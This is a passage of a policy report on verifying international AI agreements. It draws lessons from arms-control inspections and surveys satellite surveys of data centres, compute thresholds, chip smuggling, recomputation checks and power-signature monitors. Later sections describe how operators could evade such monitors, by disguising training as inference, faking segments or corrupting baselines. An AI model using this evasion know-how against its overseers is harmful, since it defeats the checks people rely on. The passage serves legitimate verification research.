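New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Verification combined satellites and other national technical means with a large database, notifications and inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that each side also promised not to interfere with the other's technical means.

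The methods made up for one another's weaknesses. Satellites could count missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors therefore visited a base and chose a missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and let them count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. If 10% of missiles had carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile, and 30 checks over three years would have had a 96% chance.

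The US State Department counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. American officials say both sides had met the limits by 2018, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended participation in 2023. The United States still had satellites, but the State Department later reported that it could not tell whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024.

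The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year "without verification". President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Both countries still have their satellites, but the treaty no longer bars either from interfering with the other's. An AI treaty could usefully include the same ban on interference and forbid states to disguise data centres.

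### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of them in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its declaration was badly incomplete. Bashar al-Assad's government had declared 27 sites. After it fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons.

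In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone was using chemicals as weapons in Syria. It interviewed victims and medical staff, examined munitions, and sent samples to more than one laboratory under a strict chain of custody. It could report the use of sarin or chlorine, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. This restriction made it easier to work in a country whose government was a suspect.

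Naming who had used a chemical weapon required a separate mandate and other evidence, such as flight records. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW did this work from 2015. After a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the team found that by-products in the samples matched a sarin ingredient from Syria's stockpile, and it blamed the Syrian government. The team could make this comparison because the OPCW had obtained samples of the stockpile during disarmament. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate that November. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the users of chemical weapons itself, which led to a new Investigation and Identification Team.

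The fiercest dispute was over Douma, where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors reached the town on 21 April. The inspectors examined two yellow gas cylinders in and on apartment buildings. In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

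Leaked documents then revealed disagreement inside the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked on the case, thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A second inspector objected to changes in a draft report. Russia and Syria had long claimed that rebels staged the attack. The OPCW answered that neither man had seen all the later evidence.

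The Investigation and Identification Team commissioned new modelling of how the cylinders fell and considered whether someone had staged the scene. In January 2023, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. After Assad lost power, medical workers told the news agency AFP that his officials had pressured them to deny the attack.

The finding is very likely right, but the OPCW handled the dissent badly by treating it largely as a breach of confidentiality. If it had published Henderson's calculations alongside its reply, other engineers could have compared the two. Investigators of AI incidents should publish dissenting analyses with their replies from the start, since experts will often disagree about why a model acted as it did.

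### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop a visit only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment but must then try to address the suspicion in some other way.

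| Agreement | Who inspects | Special right to visit an undeclared site | Use of that right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA | Special inspection | Romania in 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |
| New START | The United States and Russia | None; inspectors chose from listed sites | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The OPCW | Challenge inspection | Never |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | None | None |

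Governments evidently see risks in making a mistaken request for an inspection. The host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, which is long enough to move some kinds of evidence, and a fruitless visit would then seem to clear a guilty state. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its intelligence, and may face a challenge inspection in return. It can usually ask questions privately instead.

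Kelley argues that the IAEA has in practice forfeited its right to special inspections by hardly ever using it. Rare use also makes the next request for one even more dramatic. An AI treaty should therefore include a yearly quota of short-notice visits, as New START did, so that a visit need not imply an accusation.

### Two accusations about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a system of visits and declarations until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose honest companies' secrets. *Lessons Learned from Dismantlement of South Africa's Biological, Chemical and Nuclear Weapons* notes that South Africa broke the convention in the 1980s, and that its nuclear programme was the only one whose end was verified internationally.

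Without inspectors, the public has to judge governments' accusations. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Laos and Cambodia with fungal toxins. Refugees had described a "yellow rain", and an American laboratory had found toxins on plant material from Cambodia. British and American government laboratories found none of these toxins in many later samples.

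The yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. The biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. During a field trip to Thailand, the two were caught in a shower of such droppings themselves. Interviewers had also asked refugees leading questions. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and a few analysts still defend parts of it, but little of the physical evidence has survived scrutiny.

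A similar accusation from the same period was true. In 1980 the United States suggested that a military laboratory had caused the previous year's anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson initially found that plausible. For over a decade, no international inspectors were able to tell this true accusation from the doubtful one. After the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted military responsibility in 1992, Meselson's team went to the city and mapped the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

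A UN inquiry into yellow rain ended inconclusively in 1982. During the 1980s, the General Assembly established what became the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can send a team without a Security Council vote. The Mechanism has no permanent inspectors, so governments nominate experts and laboratories for a list. The team still needs permission to enter the country.

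The mechanism worked well in Syria in August 2013. A UN team was already in Damascus to examine earlier allegations when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta, and it reached the area five days later. The team soon reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. It could not name the attacker, but it published the directions some of the rockets had come from, and outsiders used them to look for the launch sites. Nobody has yet tested the mechanism on a biological attack.

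### Does any of this transfer to AI?

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that existing arms-control methods are ready for AI, because no accepted test shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but watching someone delete a model doesn't show whether other copies exist, and copies emit no radiation for inspectors to detect.

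Inspections can expose secrets too. Kelley writes that nearly all the American inspectors on the early Iraq missions belonged to the US intelligence community. A US Army office later released part of an Iraqi declaration that contained sensitive information about bomb design. The risk is worse for AI, because a stolen model needs only suitable chips to run, while a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could check weapons material without showing inspectors secret details. They declared the project a success but never used the equipment.

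The best argument for applying arms-control verification to AI is that large-scale AI development still depends on physical things. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which need buildings and a great deal of power. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work much as nuclear inspectors do. States would check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that no large-scale computing had gone undeclared. They think six largely independent kinds of check, from chip security features to interviews, could eventually do this, but many of the tools do not exist yet.

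The nuclear comparison is useful, but it also shows how precise accounts of computation would have to be. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If inspectors could not explain 1% of those operations, that would be enough for about a dozen training runs at the limit.

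The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, while AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below the 10²² at which the proposed monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues would let the parties lower the limits and restrict research into better methods, though such research is hard to detect.

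Supporters can fairly reply that treaties have worked with imperfect detection. If a state that cheats has a 30% chance of being caught each year, its chance of being caught within five years is 83%, which may be enough to deter it if it needs that long to build a missile force. But an illegal training run might take three months, and the chance of catching it in that time would be only about 9%. Inspectors would need to check AI training far more often, or monitor it continuously.

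Nuclear safeguards and New START are the best precedents for limits on large-scale AI development, where inspectors can count chips and compare declared work with the chips' capacity. They are poor precedents for a ban on possessing a particular AI model, because one hidden copy would defeat the ban.

For AI incidents, the chemical investigations are more useful. Their investigators also start with a harmful event and a suspect who controls much of the evidence, and they have to establish what happened before they can say who did it. Governments could copy the UN's list of experts and laboratories fairly cheaply, without first agreeing on any limits to AI. They could also require developers to keep a sealed copy of each important model, so that investigators could compare it with the traces of an attack, as the OPCW did with Syria's chemicals. The comparison would usually be less conclusive,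 since two models can produce the same text or commands.

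## Satellites, power use and intelligence on data centres

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, electricity and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph much of this. Governments and researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a site without anyone's permission, though they learn more about its computing capacity than about how it has been used.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can get it |
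|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial photographs | Buildings, cooling units, generators and construction dates | Anyone, though the sharpest images cost money |
| Thermal images from aircraft or drones | Which machines are hot at that moment | Anyone, where the law allows the flight |
| Permits and grid announcements | Planned generators, power and ownership | Anyone, where authorities publish them |
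| Company filings | Numbers and types of chips | Anyone, if the company discloses them |
| Chip sales and customs records | Where chips went, at least on paper | Partly public; sellers and governments hold the details |
| Electricity meter readings | How much power a site used, and when | The operator, its utility and authorities that can demand them |
| Intercepted messages, hacking and spies | Plans, and perhaps the purpose of a training run | Mainly intelligence agencies |

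Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own tools for checking another state from outside, such as spy satellites and message interception. New START protected these tools from interference.

### Counting fans

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed open estimates of AI data centres. The estimates initially covered 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 they covered 86 sites worldwide.

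Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures data centres. Researchers start with news, company announcements and older images. They then look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, which distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. When they read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.

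Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power available to the computing hardware:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit implied about 212 MW. The two figures agree to within about 1%, but Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it adjusted the model to fit some of its reference data. It estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The true figure for a site listed at 200 MW is therefore probably between 143 and 280 MW.

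The researchers made a larger mistake at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they first misidentified the cooling equipment. They estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. The model doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

Permits are a useful check on a data centre's power capacity. Air-quality permits often list the model and capacity of each turbine, according to Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects. But permits describe plans, which can change, and many places don't put them online. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW.

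Estimating how much computing a site's power supports is harder. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from the owner's likely purchases and the date the site opened. Its *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from the equivalent of 97,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 53,000, mainly because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

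Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The missing capacity isn't necessarily secret, because the group concentrates on large, recent sites, most of them in the United States, and its usual threshold is about 100 MW.

### The turbines in Memphis

Images taken from outside a data centre can settle a dispute about something visible. In 2025, a thermal survey tested a claim about the gas turbines powering xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, later called Colossus 1.

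The survey came from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group that represents opponents of the turbines. The centre gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. It asked the county health department for the site's permits in August 2024, after residents reported turbines there, and learned that there were none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April the centre and SouthWings, which supplied the flight, photographed 35 turbines at the site.

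Days later, Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were running. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reports that he attributed this figure to xAI. It also quotes the centre's description of xAI's position, that the company was "merely storing" the others.

The centre arranged another flight and published thermal images on 24 April. Gas Outlook reported that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. A turbine can stay warm for a while after it stops, but it is unlikely that 18 had all stopped just before the flight. xAI could have started more turbines after the mayor spoke, but the images are still very strong evidence against the claim that more than half were in storage.

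The county held a public hearing the next day, but the authorities were slow to act on the evidence. The survey had established how many turbines were hot, but not whether running them was legal. In June the centre threatened to sue on behalf of the civil rights group NAACP, and xAI then removed the turbines that its permit application did not cover. The county approved the other 15 in July and said that "temporary" turbines needed no permit. A local board dismissed the centre's appeal as moot in December. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even temporary turbines need permits.

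Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* wrongly said that xAI had permission to run 15 turbines. In April 2025, xAI had only applied for permission.

The news organisation Floodlight later used the same method across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power its second site, Colossus 2. The MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted turbines fueling AI data centers and polluting communities* says Floodlight's thermal drone footage showed more than a dozen turbines running without permits. The foundation funds both Floodlight and the law centre, but each collected its own images. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March 2026. In April the NAACP filed a lawsuit about 27 turbines that it said were running illegally, and in May it asked the court to shut them down.

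### How long would a banned training run take?

A good estimate of a data centre's power, such as the one for Colossus 2, is little help in checking a limit on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 946 MW. This figure is based partly on a filing to potential investors by the owner, SpaceX, which lists clusters of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 chips, with about 830 MW of server power in total. Epoch AI adds 14% for other equipment. Its outside checks gave slightly lower estimates of about 850 MW from the cooling and 900 MW from the power supply.

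| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Chips | 440,000 | SpaceX's filing, if the last cluster is complete |
| Power per chip | 2.15 kW | 946 MW ÷ 440,000, including the chip's share of other equipment |
| Peak speed per chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | Epoch AI's total for the site ÷ 440,000 |
| Useful speed per chip | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Assumption: one fifth of the peak |

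The whole site would then perform 4.4 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. It would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, in

10²⁶ ÷ (4.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 227,000 seconds, or about 2.6 days

If the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, and the number of chips changes in proportion, the run would take between 1.9 and 3.7 days. In a year the site could complete nearly 140 such runs, or none if its owner used the chips to answer customers' questions or split them among many smaller jobs. xAI, Anthropic and the programming company Cursor all use the site, and an aerial photograph can't show whose work is running.

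Electricity readings would help a little in working out what a data centre is doing. Epoch AI's *Data centers* says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. A reading near zero would rule out a large run, but many legitimate workloads could explain a high one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify a site's work from its power use if a state was trying to disguise it. Inspectors would need access to the chips or their records.

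Outside parties who rely on satellites lack the usage records that let computing providers check how much compute a developer used. This is a weak point in an argument that supporters of compute limits often make. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists external verification as an advantage of such limits, because outside parties such as computing providers can check a developer's compute use without learning its secrets.

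### Outside estimates and Anthropic's own figure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates of training compute with a company's own account. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he said most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

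Days earlier, former White House AI adviser David Sacks had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He may still be right about the very largest models, since Kaplan wrote about most Claude models, not all.

Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who comments on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the original training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If those models are among the ones below 10²⁶, his guess was at least three times too high. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he explained the error by revising his assumptions about the models' size, the number format used in training and how efficiently Anthropic ran its chips, none of which can be seen from outside a data centre.

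An investigator who relied on such an estimate could have wrongly accused Anthropic of training a model above a legal threshold. The opposite mistake is also possible, because Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient and in staying below regulatory thresholds. Outsiders can't test Kaplan's statement with photographs, because the data centres would have looked the same if the company had used three times as much computing.

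His statement also makes secret projects look easier. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, called the statement "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a developer outside the monitored sites might soon have enough chips to build a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He is right that compute limits can still be useful, but the statement means they have to be lower to cover the same abilities, and smaller runs are harder to find.

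### Small sites and smuggled chips

On the same assumptions about chips, a developer that took 90 days could perform 10²⁶ operations with about 12,900 chips and 28 MW. Such a site would be far smaller than Colossus 2 and well below Epoch AI's usual threshold for listing. Reaching the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues proposed would take only about 130 chips and 0.3 MW in the same time. Nvidia sells racks of 72 such chips, so two racks would be enough, and no satellite could detect them inside an office building.

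Developers can also spread a run across several sites. Three 5,000-chip sites could together do the work of the 28 MW site while drawing about 11 MW each, although slow connections between them would waste some of their capacity. A hidden site would also be among many other data centres. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 633 large data centres in China in 2023.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. But this works only if chips stay at their recorded locations, and smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China despite American export controls.

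In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said that people in a related scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, alleging that they had set out dummy servers to fool auditors after the real ones had gone to China. If so, inspectors who visit a warehouse also need to check that the servers work.

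Investigators can follow a particular shipment with serial numbers, invoices, customs forms and messages between the buyers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. Public sales figures are a much less reliable guide. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but sent less than 2% of its shipments by value there. Most of the difference probably comes from multinational companies that pay their bills through Singapore, so it isn't by itself evidence of smuggling.

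Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable speed for older chips, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 140,000 would take about three weeks. The chips probably went to many different buyers, each of whom would need longer. Still, the uncertainty is large enough to matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to sign a treaty.

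### Evidence a government can't show

Intelligence agencies may know more than outside observers. An intercepted message, for example, could reveal that a company had started a banned training run, which counting a data centre's cooling fans could not. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a public estimate and expresses hope that the US government has a credible secret one.

Baker and colleagues include national intelligence as one of their six layers of verification. They say its advantage is that a state can use it without the other side's cooperation, but that it is more adversarial than other methods and harder for third parties to verify. They give satellite images and open-source information a smaller, supplementary role.

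Publishing intelligence can reveal how a government obtained it. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch. It was far sharper than commercial satellite images, and amateur astronomers soon worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. Publishing an intercepted message is riskier still, because the sender can change phones or passwords the same day. Governments therefore often publish a conclusion and withhold the evidence.

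When a government keeps its intelligence secret, other states have much weaker evidence. Suppose a government gives a 10% chance that a rival has started a banned training run, then intercepts a message that is 20 times as likely if the run exists. Its estimate should rise to about 69%. A neutral state sees only the public accusation. If it thinks the government would make such an accusation 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the accusation is only three times as likely if the run exists, and the neutral state's estimate should rise from 10% to 25%. Both are reasoning correctly, but the government might leave a treaty while the neutral state would barely support an inspection.

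Even published intelligence may not persuade its audience. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of an Iraqi munitions site and said that vehicles there were a sign of chemical weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, replied nine days later that the activity could just as easily have been routine. The photographs were genuine, but Powell's interpretation was wrong. An image of a data centre would present the same problem, because a legal training run and a banned one look identical from above.

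A government can sometimes get around this by pointing others to evidence they can check themselves. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, which many analysts suspect had help from an intelligence service, revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. That December an American research institute published commercial satellite images of the site, and international inspectors who visited in February 2003 found centrifuges for enriching uranium. Other governments then no longer had to trust the original source. An AI treaty could work in a similar way if intelligence could trigger an inspection, but the inspectors would need to arrive before anyone deleted the model.

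### After an incident

These methods are of little use for finding out what an AI agent did. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Even if each had kept a whole chip busy, at 2.15 kW per chip they would have drawn only 2.6 MW, or 0.3% of the capacity of a site like Colossus 2. Ordinary changes in demand would hide that. High-resolution satellite images are also too infrequent to reliably capture a short attack. Epoch AI's page on Colossus 2 lists five over the site's whole history, while the recovered log of the Hugging Face attack covers four days.

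Outsiders could use thermal images to check some promises that a company makes after an incident. Cold cooling equipment, for example, would support a claim that an entire data centre had been shut down. But outsiders might see no change if the company stopped running a single model, because it could use the same chips for other work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing among different uses. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures, which cannot be observed from outside the company.

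Signals intelligence is the main exception, because an agency that had recorded traffic to or from the attacking machines might be able to trace the operator. The agency could still struggle to convince the public. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a destructive attack on Sony Pictures and said it had to withhold some evidence to protect its sources. Many security researchers doubted the accusation. The New York Times reported a month later that the National Security Agency had broken into North Korean networks years before the attack, which would explain the government's confidence. The Justice Department made a much stronger public case in 2018, in a criminal complaint of more than 170 pages. The complaint drew heavily on e-mail and social media records that investigators had obtained with search warrants and could therefore describe openly.

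## Checks on chips and computations inside data centres

Few states or companies would show inspectors their models and code to prove that they were keeping a promise to run only permitted AI work, so researchers have looked for ways to check the work without revealing it. Some of the parts they need are on sale and others have worked in laboratory tests, often on a single chip, but the full system is still only a proposal.

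### One check from start to finish

The main proposal is to recompute small, randomly chosen pieces of the work. Baker and colleagues describe versions of it, as do Scher and Thiergart. For example, if an operator says that it spent 100 days training a permitted model on 10,000 chips, a verifier would recompute a few random pieces of that training to check the claim.

1. During training, the operator saves a copy of the unfinished model every 14 minutes or so, which divides the run into 10,000 segments.
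2. It computes a hash of each copy, of the training program and of the data, and gives the inspector only the hashes, which fix the files without revealing them.
3. The inspector picks some segments at random.
4. The operator loads the files for those segments onto a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers in a guarded room. The inspector supplies the computers, so they should calculate honestly. The operator controls everything that leaves the room, so the inspector learns only whether each segment passed.
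5. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, recomputes each segment from its starting copy, and compares the result with the next copy.

The cost depends on how large a violation the inspector is willing to miss. If the operator faked some segments and used the chips for something else during that time, the formula for sampling small collections gives these figures:

| False segments | Segments to recompute for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the original computing |
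|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 30 | 0.3% |
| 100 | About 295 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,589 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the whole run would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, would fill about 3% of the segments, and recomputing about 100 segments would probably expose it. A hidden run of 10²² operations would fill only three segments, and the inspector would have to recompute about 63% of the declared run to have the same chance of exposing it.

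These figures assume that a false segment always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to produce files that pass without doing the declared work. They suggest further tests, such as requiring the operator to use a verifiably random starting point and order of training data. Early experiments support some of these tests, but nobody knows which combination would be enough.

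### Why honest results can differ

Repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if the original was reported honestly. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant figures, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. AI chips add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling together. A tiny difference in a total can change one word of a model's answer, which can change all the words after it.

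In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

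Baker and colleagues think operators can remove all the main sources of variation when a finished model is answering questions. To do this, an operator would record the random numbers it used, replay requests in their original groups, and do the arithmetic in whole numbers with agreed rounding rules. Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic computers.

Matching results across different chips is harder, especially in training. In 2024 the computer scientists Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained models on three types of Nvidia chip and got identical results. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

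An inspector could accept small differences instead, but might then miss a real change. That risk may be manageable for some violations. In November 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published a method that could detect almost perfectly, from about 300 tokens of output, whether a provider had swapped a model for a cheaper, less precise version.

### Was there time for anything else?

Even if every declared result is genuine, the chips may have had time for other work. Inspectors would therefore also need "compute accounting":

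unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours needed for the verified work

The last quantity is difficult to estimate because chips run at anything from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software. If the inspector assumes that the operator's software reaches 40% but it reaches 50%, the declared work needs only four fifths of the time the inspector expects. In the example above, the other fifth would be enough for eight hidden runs of 10²⁴ operations.

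### Six layers

Recomputation and power measurements together make up one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement on its own, so anyone cheating would have to get past all of them.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness, as judged in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips record and sign what they run | Limited versions exist, but are probably hackable | The inspector may not trust the chips' makers |
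| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Largely unbuilt | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Check that the declared work is real and explains the chips' activity | Partly unsolved, but could be added to existing chips | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Ready | A state may choose loyal staff |
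| Interviews | Expose inconsistent accounts | Ready | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other side's help | In use | Other states can't easily check it |

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. Any of them might have reported a violation or struggled to lie about it. This protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

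Chips already have some useful security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data, so an inspector can test a model without seeing it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

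Nvidia has extended Confidential Computing to the AI chips within a server, but a large training run uses thousands of chips in many servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that Confidential Computing does not yet work across several AI chips at once, which Nvidia's extension appears to have made out of date.

Security is a bigger problem. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat these protections on recent Intel and AMD processors, and undermine Nvidia's. A data centre's operator always has physical access. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

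Network taps avoid the need to trust the AI chips, but they have to handle huge amounts of data. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples or analyse the data immediately.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the connections between a data centre and the outside world. A device would hash everything that entered or left and give the inspector only the hashes. The operator would keep the original data and produce any item the inspector asked for, so the inspector could check a random sample.

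The device should make it hard for an operator to get the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. Nobody has built it, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

### Listening to the power supply

Power measurements have produced the most detailed recent results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it worked on 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Software trained on the recordings could distinguish training, inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

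They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a detector that had seen only the other three. The detector caught training at least 99% of the time with three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% of the time with the fourth. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would hinder a cheat even if the disguises worked.

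In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a different approach on the same type of chip. His software learned only what permitted work looked like and treated everything else as suspicious. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

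At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector looking for a large training run could ignore isolated alarms, since a real run should set off thousands at once, but this approach remains to be tested. Kimpson used one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

The method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice. But if an operator has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these failures, but not all.

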